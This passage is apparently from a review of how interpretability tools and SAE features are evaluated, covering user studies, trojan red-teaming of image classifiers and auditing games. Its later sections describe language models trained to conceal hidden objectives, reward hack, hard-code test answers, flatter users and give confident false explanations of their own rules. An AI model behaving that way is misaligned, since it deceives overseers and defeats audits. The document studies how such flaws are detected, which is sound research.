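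Interviews are good at uncovering problems like these because a single participant can reveal one. With five participants, the chance that at least one runs into a problem is 83% if it affects 30% of users, but only about 23% if it affects 5%. Five interviews therefore give a reasonable list of common difficulties, but the absence of a complaint is weak evidence that a problem does not exist, and the number of people who complain is a poor estimate of how common it is.

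ConceptViz's steering view scored 4.58, but one participant in the study by Li and colleagues said that users sometimes needed several attempts to learn anything meaningful from it. The same participant noticed that the map did not always separate features relevant to the query from irrelevant ones. Another said that choosing an SAE well required knowing how early and late layers differ. This is an obstacle for beginners, and the study did not include any.

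The ten participants in the ConceptExplainer study were deep learning non-experts, the tool's intended users. They thought aloud as they worked, while an administrator checked whether they understood the tasks and the display. They examined what influenced single classes, compared pairs of classes that the network often confused, and looked for concepts shared by seven kinds of vehicle. Two of them noticed, without prompting, that some photographs labelled "tiger cat" showed tigers.

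Participants who were new to the method correctly found tigers mislabelled as "tiger cat". But the designers had found the same error in one of their own scenarios, and they included "tiger cat" among the classes for the tasks. The study therefore shows that novices can spot a labelling error when the tool directs them to a class that contains one, but not whether they would choose that class from among 1,000.

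Participants also had difficulties that the mostly positive ratings do not show. Some got stuck trying to interpret concepts that had no visible theme. Three found individual images confusing. For instance, one could not understand why the network had correctly classified taxis when every concept seemed to count against that label. The tool estimates the influence of each concept separately, so participants could not use it to answer this question. Its designers suggested showing how concepts combine, since an image with both white fur and snow might affect the network differently from an image with only one.

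### A review of 52 systems

These studies are fairly typical of the field. Subramonyam and Hullman started with 414 papers from 2010 to 2022, narrowed them to 76, and analysed 52 in detail. The sample includes ActiVis, LSTMVis, Summit, NeuroCartography and ConceptExplainer. To qualify, a paper had to include some kind of evaluation and explain how its tool could lead to changes in a machine-learning system, such as corrected data or a different model design. The reviewers recorded what, if anything, happened after someone formed an insight.

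| What the paper described | Papers out of 52 |
|---|---|
| An action based on an insight, either taken or proposed | 42 |
| An action that someone actually took | 27 |
| An action that an expert took | 15 |
| The effect of an action on the model | 19 |

In the other 12 of the 27 papers that described a real action, only the tool's designers had acted. Ten papers described no action, real or proposed, although one of their tools was meant for teaching beginners.

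Presumably, the 19 papers that describe an effect are all among the 27 with a real action. If so, about 70% of the papers in which someone acted also reported what happened. A larger share of papers lacked the action itself, as nobody acted on an insight in nearly half the sample. Many papers presented tools as a way to help people improve models but described no attempt to do so.

A measured improvement in a model also doesn't show by itself that the tool helped. In one of the reviewed papers, an expert added batch normalisation, a common technique for stabilising training, and retrained the model, which lowered its error by 9%. The expert might well have tried this without the tool. To find out how much the tool contributed, a study would need to compare several experts who used it with others who had the same amount of time and used their usual methods.

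All 52 papers included case studies, which could involve real experts or invented users. About two-thirds also reported users' opinions, but only eight measured how well users performed, for example by timing them or scoring their answers. Papers usually treated an expert's observation as valid because an expert had made it. Only a couple checked whether an insight still held under other conditions, such as a different input or model.

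The experts were often few and closely involved in the projects. The early studies that informed the designs had between 2 and 20 participants, and in three papers the designers were the experts. In several papers, the same experts later evaluated the finished tool. They were convenient evaluators because they already understood the problem and the interface, but someone who requested a display is likely to approve of it and may need less help with it than a new user. Subramonyam and Hullman compare this to overfitting, in which a model performs better on the examples it was built on than on new ones.

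The exact counts might differ with another pair of reviewers, because these two coded only the first five papers together and then split the rest. The sample was not meant to be comprehensive, and it ends before researchers began building tools for SAE features. It also excludes papers without an evaluation, which may make the field look better tested than it is.

### The case for expert judgement

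Wu, Deng and colleagues (2022) take a more sympathetic view of such tools in *In Defence of Visual Analytics Systems*. They interviewed 24 researchers about criticisms their systems had received in peer review, and sorted the 257 examples into 36 types. They then asked 17 researchers how to respond to each type. All the interviewees had built systems of this kind, so they had an interest in defending them.

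Wu and colleagues trace much of the dispute over evaluation to a tension between building software for a specific problem and producing general knowledge. Designers work closely with particular users, so their evidence is qualitative and partly subjective, while computer science tends to prefer measurements. Reviewers also have no shared standard for judging these systems. Of 30 recent papers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 27 listed an evaluation among their contributions, so the dispute is more about what counts as a good evaluation than about whether designers evaluate their tools.

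There are good reasons to judge an exploratory tool by how experts use it. The tool is meant to help people find things nobody had thought to look for, so a researcher can't list every correct answer in advance. Set tasks may favour displays that make familiar patterns obvious. An expert can recognise that a finding is new or important, which a student with 30 minutes and an unfamiliar model usually can't. One valuable discovery may also justify a tool even if most sessions produce nothing.

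The LAPEX study gives this argument some support, because accuracy scores alone would not have shown that generated images led people to trust an empty region, or why. Vanbrabant and colleagues therefore recommend studying how people explore and form hypotheses, as well as whether their answers are correct.

An expert's approval is still not good evidence that a finding is true, because annotators in the BERT study found patterns even for random directions. Experts may be better able to reject an implausible pattern, but they can also come up with a convincing explanation for a false one. They are more reliable judges of whether a finding would matter if it were true.

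The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Subramonyam and Hullman accept case studies as a way to explore new designs, and object mainly when designers use them to claim that a tool improves machine learning in general. One of the researchers whom Wu and colleagues interviewed likewise warns designers not to exaggerate the scope of their systems. Wu and colleagues also consider an evaluation flawed when its participants do not match the intended users. ConceptViz has this problem to some extent, since its designers built it for experts on language models but tested it on students, most of whom had no experience in explainability research.

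How much evidence a tool needs depends on what its designers claim. A detailed case study can support the claim that a tool helped one expert find a particular problem, if someone confirms that the problem exists. Li and colleagues make a broader claim, that ConceptViz "enhances interpretability research". Supporting it would require showing that researchers find correct features faster or in greater numbers with ConceptViz than with the tools they already have.

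Designers could make case studies more informative without running a large experiment. Subramonyam and Hullman recommend reporting how long users need to learn a tool, where they get confused or fail, and how much time and effort the published insights took. For a tool that researchers use over several months, a log of every session would provide most of this information. The log would include sessions that led to nothing and findings that later turned out to be wrong.

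## Tests of whether users' conclusions are correct

Researchers can say that a finding was wrong only if they can establish the right answer. Some experimenters ask people to predict something that a program can measure, such as which image activates a unit. Others plant a flaw in a network and count how often people or AI agents find it.

### Predicting what activates a unit

Summit and the activation atlas both rely on feature visualisations. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how much people learn from these synthetic images in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for one channel of InceptionV1, then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel more strongly. In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time when the references were synthetic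 images and 92% of the time when they were photographs from a dataset. Without references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. They answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images.

These percentages include lucky guesses. If a person knows the answer on a share *k* of the trials and guesses on the rest, with a chance *c* of being right, the expected score is *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, so

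$$k = \frac{p - c}{1 - c}.$$

On this simple assumption, participants knew the answer on 64% of the trials with synthetic images and 84% with photographs.

A second experiment, with 23 participants, found no significant difference between laypeople and people familiar with such networks. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, which is how Summit first presents a channel, accuracy fell to 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. It would therefore help Summit users to look at a channel's example patches too.

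The task was easy by design, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's activations. Users of a class attribution graph usually have a harder question, such as whether a channel responds to the hand or the fish in a photograph that contains both. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested a question closer to this one. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. Participants chose the copy they thought would activate the channel more strongly. The study had 323 crowdworkers, and the main comparison used 50 in each of five groups.

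| Reference images | Which photograph (2020) | Which covered copy (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| Both kinds | Not tested | 66–67% |

All the references helped a little, none clearly more than the others. A person who ignored them and always picked the copy with the main object uncovered would have scored about 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowdworkers, so carelessness does not explain the low scores. The test used squares of only one size, and smaller or better-fitting ones might have made the cause easier to isolate.

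*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the 2020 task with 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. People scored about 80% with photographs, which again helped more than synthetic images. Larger networks did not make the task easier, and no newer network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

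For two of the networks, the researchers then kept the same references but replaced the most extreme test photographs with slightly less extreme ones, from the 99th percentile of each unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. A user who has studied a unit's top-activating examples may therefore know very little about how it responds to a typical image. This result is consistent with the problem of feature pages listing only the strongest examples, although none of these experiments involved SAEs.

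These three experiments date from a period when researchers mostly studied single units of image classifiers. Prediction is still a standard way to test explanations, but in the newest experiments, AI agents predict how a language model will behave.

### When annotators agree

*Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2018) tested whether different people see the same thing in a display. The study used a classifier of bird species. For each of 12 species, a small additional network reproduced the classifier's score using 5 units instead of 4,096. The program then drew activation maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that most affect a unit. Five annotators sorted the maps into groups and gave each group a name, such as "eye" or "open wing".

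The annotators largely agreed on which maps had a meaning they could name. For most species, each annotator left about 20% to 40% of the maps unnamed, often because the map highlighted the edge of the picture or a patch of background.

To compare two people's groups, the researchers matched each group from one person with at most one from the other, then calculated the share of maps that both people had put in matched groups. Suppose one annotator sorts 100 maps into 40 for "eye" and 60 for "wing", while another has the same 40 for "eye" but splits the rest into 35 for "open wing" and 25 for "body". The best one-to-one match covers 40 + 35 maps, for a score of 0.75. If one group may match several, the score is 1. In the study, the average score was 0.78 with one-to-one matching and 0.91 when one group could match several. The names agreed less well. Only 57% of the maps in one-to-one matches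 had equivalent names, though the figure was 98% when names such as "wing" and "wing and eye" also counted as a match.

The scores are not corrected for chance agreement. If two annotators each randomly put 80% of the maps in one group and the rest in another, they would still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. An average of 0.78 may therefore be less impressive than it looks, depending on how uneven the groups were.

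More importantly, the study had no correct answer to compare the names with. Even if five people agree that a map highlights an eye, the classifier may be responding to the colour of the feathers around it. In the later BERT study, annotators agreed on patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons, which makes agreement even weaker evidence that a name is correct. Agreement can show that a display is not hopelessly ambiguous, but confirming a name requires an experiment on the network, such as changing the feathers while leaving the eye alone.

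### Planted flaws in image classifiers

A planted flaw gives the experimenter a right answer about the whole network. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, trained an image classifier to make 12 specific mistakes, called trojans. In each one, a trigger makes the network choose a wrong class:

- **Patches:** a small picture pasted into the image. A smiley face made the network answer "bullfrog" 96% of the time.
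- **Styles:** a texture applied to the whole image, such as elephant skin, which led to "ice cream".
- **Natural objects:** something that really appears in the photograph. A fork led to "cicada" 31% of the time.

The researchers ran nine methods that synthesise or assemble images to show what makes a network predict a class. They surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups saw the output of one method each, and the tenth saw the output of all nine. For each trojan, participants picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

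With any single method, people found the right trigger no more than 50% of the time on average. By the formula above, a score of 50% would mean participants knew the answer in about 43% of cases. Participants did best with all the methods together, but the improvement over the best single method was not statistically significant. None of the methods worked for the style trojans.

The program made feature visualisations of the ten neurons in the second-to-last layer that most increased the score for the wrong class. These were less helpful than visualisations of that class's output neuron. This is the study's most relevant result for graphs like Summit's, which show internal neurons. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually activates a pattern across many neurons, and that a picture of one neuron also includes much that is unrelated to the trigger. An activation atlas, which visualises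 averages of whole activation vectors, might avoid the first problem, but the study did not include one.

Participants had two large advantages over a developer looking for real mistakes. The methods were already targeted at the affected class, so participants did not have to search all 1,000 classes, and the right answer was always among the eight options. However, they could not explore, because they were filling in a survey about fixed pictures. An interactive tool might have let them test a hunch by pasting a fork into a new photograph.

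### From the 2025 auditing game to AuditBench

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other people try to identify it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a language model trained to have an objective related to reward hacking (earning a high score in training by exploiting faults in the scoring) and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

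The game shows that people can uncover a hidden objective, but the number of successful teams doesn't measure how much SAEs helped. The summary in *AuditBench* does not specify what each team could access, or what SAEs contributed beyond what teams could learn by reading the training data or questioning the model. Marks and colleagues also used methods that need no access to activations, such as having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Even a full record of the four teams would be weak evidence about any one tool. If the team that failed was the only one without a certain tool, that match would occur by chance one time in four.

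Games with human auditors are also hard to repeat, because nobody can search for the same flaw twice. AuditBench therefore uses an AI agent as the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents describing it, and used a weaker and a stronger method to train the models not to disclose it.

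The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target and use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. An open-ended question like this has no fixed chance level, so the agent with chat alone serves as the baseline. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
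| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs provided little benefit on any of the four types of model. The five other tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models trained with documents and the weaker concealment, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models with the stronger concealment.

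Sheshadri and colleagues describe one case in which SAEs clearly helped. The target model criticised AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs. With SAEs it succeeded in 8, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about policy. For a single model, a gap this wide in favour of SAEs would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But the researchers picked this example from 56 models, and it was among the 12 they had used while developing their tools. Three other tools did better on it, with 14 or 15 successes.

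In another case, the agent failed to use a good clue from the SAE. The target model wrote programs that passed tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. A feature page can present the right information, but the user still has to turn "this feature is active" into a specific suspicion.

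The table may also exaggerate the advantage of methods that use no activations. The three most successful ones had a helper model that wrote varied prompts, and without it they were no better than chat alone. The SAE tool showed features from 50 fixed, generic prompts, so the difference in prompts might explain the gap. A fairer comparison would also compute the SAE features on the helper model's prompts.

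### Do internal features add anything?

Benchmarks from later in 2026 control more carefully for what an auditor could learn by questioning the model. For *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models based on Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Each input has ten fields. In one example, the rule depends on whether oversight is low, logging is off and a risk estimate is above 70, and the other seven fields are irrelevant.

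A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third learned to give a confident but false explanation, and a third received no training in explanation. An AI agent saw a model's answers to 10 inputs, and in some cases the output of one interpretability method, then predicted the model's answers to 90 more inputs. The rules gave each answer between 40% and 60% of the time, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

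Asking models to explain themselves worked at least as well as any method that examined the models' internals, provided their explanations were truthful. When the explanations were untruthful, gradient methods, which estimate how much a small change to each field would affect the answer, added 3 to 5 percentage points. SAE features with automatic explanations provided no reliable benefit, and neither did the kind of circuit tracing that produces prompt attribution graphs.

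Zhong and colleagues explain that gradients track which fields affect the decision, whereas most of the other methods mainly reflect which fields and values are in the input. A feature for risk can be active on every input that mentions risk, even if the rule ignores it. For the same reason, the hand channels in Summit's tench graph are not evidence that the network uses hands. The SAEs may also have been at a disadvantage because they were trained before the rules were planted, so they may have had no feature for what the models had newly learned.

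AuditBench and Pando both use planted behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead studied mistakes and oddities that language models produce on their own. For instance, they gave Gemma-3-27B a short program whose function took two parameters called "max" and "min", and the model stated the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 answers. When an AI investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

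Experiments like this one provide claims that are known to be true or false. Each claim is that a particular edit to the prompt would substantially change how often the behaviour occurs. The researchers count a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15. The false claims are plausible because they come from ideas that the investigator considered worth testing.

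A second agent then judged the claims. It always saw the original conversation, and in some conditions it could also make up to five requests to a tool that reads activations. One request to the SAE tool returned the 15 most active features, with their explanations, at each of up to 32 tokens. The other two tools used language models to describe activations or answer questions about them. With any of the three tools, the agent judged the claims no better than it did from the conversation alone. This was true for two target models and for agents from three companies, even after another model spent a night trying to find better prompts and settings.

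The tools changed the agent's answers, but the cases where they helped were offset by cases where they misled it. Their output typically mentioned both the thing being edited and the behaviour without connecting the two. For one tool, the output explicitly stated that the first caused the second for only 0.6% of the claims whose edits changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and other interventions because these come close to running the experiment whose result the agent is supposed to predict. Their finding therefore applies to reading features, not to experimenting with them.

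They also write that all three kinds of tool had helped in earlier auditing games, and cite AuditBench as an example. This overstates the usefulness of SAEs, which hardly helped there. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, also reports no clear gains for AI agents from tools that answer questions about activations, but it relies on work by Karvonen and colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation.

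Some results are positive. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an agent that looked for biases planted in models for clinical use. All three tools that used the models' internals helped it find biases about race, but steering reduced the share of age biases it found by 21 percentage points. Access to a model's internals can help find some flaws, and gradients gave small gains in Pando, but SAE features have not reliably improved on simpler methods across these benchmarks.

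These benchmarks don't show whether visual tools help people, because the agents received features as text, without a map, a graph or linked views. The experiments test the information on a feature page, and a good display can't add information that the page lacks. But a display could help a person notice a pattern that an agent overlooks in a long list, or it could confuse a person who would have understood the list.

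### Why planted flaws differ from natural ones

Planted flaws often leave traces that natural ones do not. Casper and colleagues note that trojans create unusually strong associations between trigger and response, so finding them may be much easier than finding real bugs. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a language model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, interpretable part of its activations.

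Karvonen and colleagues describe how an auditor can exploit this. In one game, researchers had trained a model to keep a secret word. The auditor could see which concepts were active just before the model's reply and pick out one unrelated to the prompt. This strategy fails for the "max" and "min" mistake because the cause is in the prompt. Features for parameters, ranges and random numbers would all look normal, and the hard part is working out which part of the prompt caused the error.

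Results also depend on how researchers plant the flaw. For the same 14 behaviours in AuditBench, tools succeeded on average 51.3% of the time against models trained with documents and the weaker concealment, and 22.2% of the time against models trained with conversations and the stronger concealment. Nobody knows which method, if any, resembles how flaws arise in ordinary training.

An auditor in a game also knows that there is a flaw and can stop after finding one, whereas a developer with an ordinary model doesn't know how many flaws it has. AuditBench lets an auditor make nine wrong guesses alongside a right one without penalty, but a developer spends time on each false suspicion. A fairer test would include some models with no planted flaw and count the false alarms.

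Planted flaws are not always easier to find than natural ones, however. Researchers sometimes train a model to hide a planted flaw, and few ordinary bugs are hidden this way. The SAEs in Pando might also have done better on rules that the model had learned before researchers trained the SAEs. Results on planted flaws can therefore overstate or understate how well a tool would work on natural ones. Testing on natural behaviours avoids some of these problems but introduces others. Karvonen and colleagues could include only behaviours whose causes they could isolate by editing a prompt, and developers need interpretability tools least in those cases.

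### A small study of one interface

None of these experiments isolates the interface's effect on whether users reach correct conclusions. The prediction tests and the trojan survey used fixed pictures, the benchmarks used AI agents, and most user studies of complete tools had no right answers to check users' conclusions against. A small study could isolate this effect by giving people the same data in two interfaces and testing their claims on the model.

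The news classifier from the SAEfarer study would suit this purpose, since it makes natural mistakes and takes little compute to rerun. One interface would be SAEfarer with its linked views. The other would be a plain table, searchable and sortable, with the same features, example texts, error rates and confusion matrices. Participants must be able to look up every fact in both, or the study would repeat the weakness of the Embedding Comparator's evaluation, in which only one interface had a ready-made ranking.

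Twenty-four people who have trained text classifiers but have used neither interface would spend 40 minutes with each. They would investigate a different type of mistake each time, such as Sci/Tech articles that the model labels Business. Half would start with SAEfarer, and each type of mistake would appear equally often with each interface. Someone other than the tool's designers would run the sessions.

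In each session, participants would do two things:

1. Write up to five claims of the form "If you remove X from these articles, the model will change its answer."
2. Judge 20 prepared claims of the same form, ten true and ten false, and say how confident they are. Guessing would give 50%.

A researcher who does not know which interface a claim came from would test it on up to 50 new articles to which it applies. For each article, the researcher would make the edit and also a control edit that removes the same number of other words, since shortening a text may itself change the answer. A claim would count as true if the edit changed the model's answer at least 50 percentage points more often than the control did, and as false if the difference was 15 points or less. Karvonen and colleagues used the same thresholds. Claims in between would count as undecided, and the prepared set would exclude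 them. As in their study, the false claims should be plausible ideas that failed when tested.

The main result would be the difference in accuracy on the prepared claims. If people score around 65%, and the benefit of the linked views varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 24 participants would give about an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 11 points. The study could easily miss a smaller benefit. Using one interface may affect how people use the other, so the researchers should also report results from the first sessions separately, although these would give a less precise estimate.

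The claims participants write themselves would show whether the linked views help people come up with ideas as well as judge them. If people wrote more claims with SAEfarer but a smaller share were true, the interface would be encouraging speculation. If they were equally accurate but more confident, it would be making them overconfident, as the static map in the LAPEX study may have done. Equal results on every measure would suggest that any benefit large enough for the study to detect comes from the data rather than the display. The researchers could add a third group that sees only the articles and the model's predictions to test whether the SAE features themselves help.
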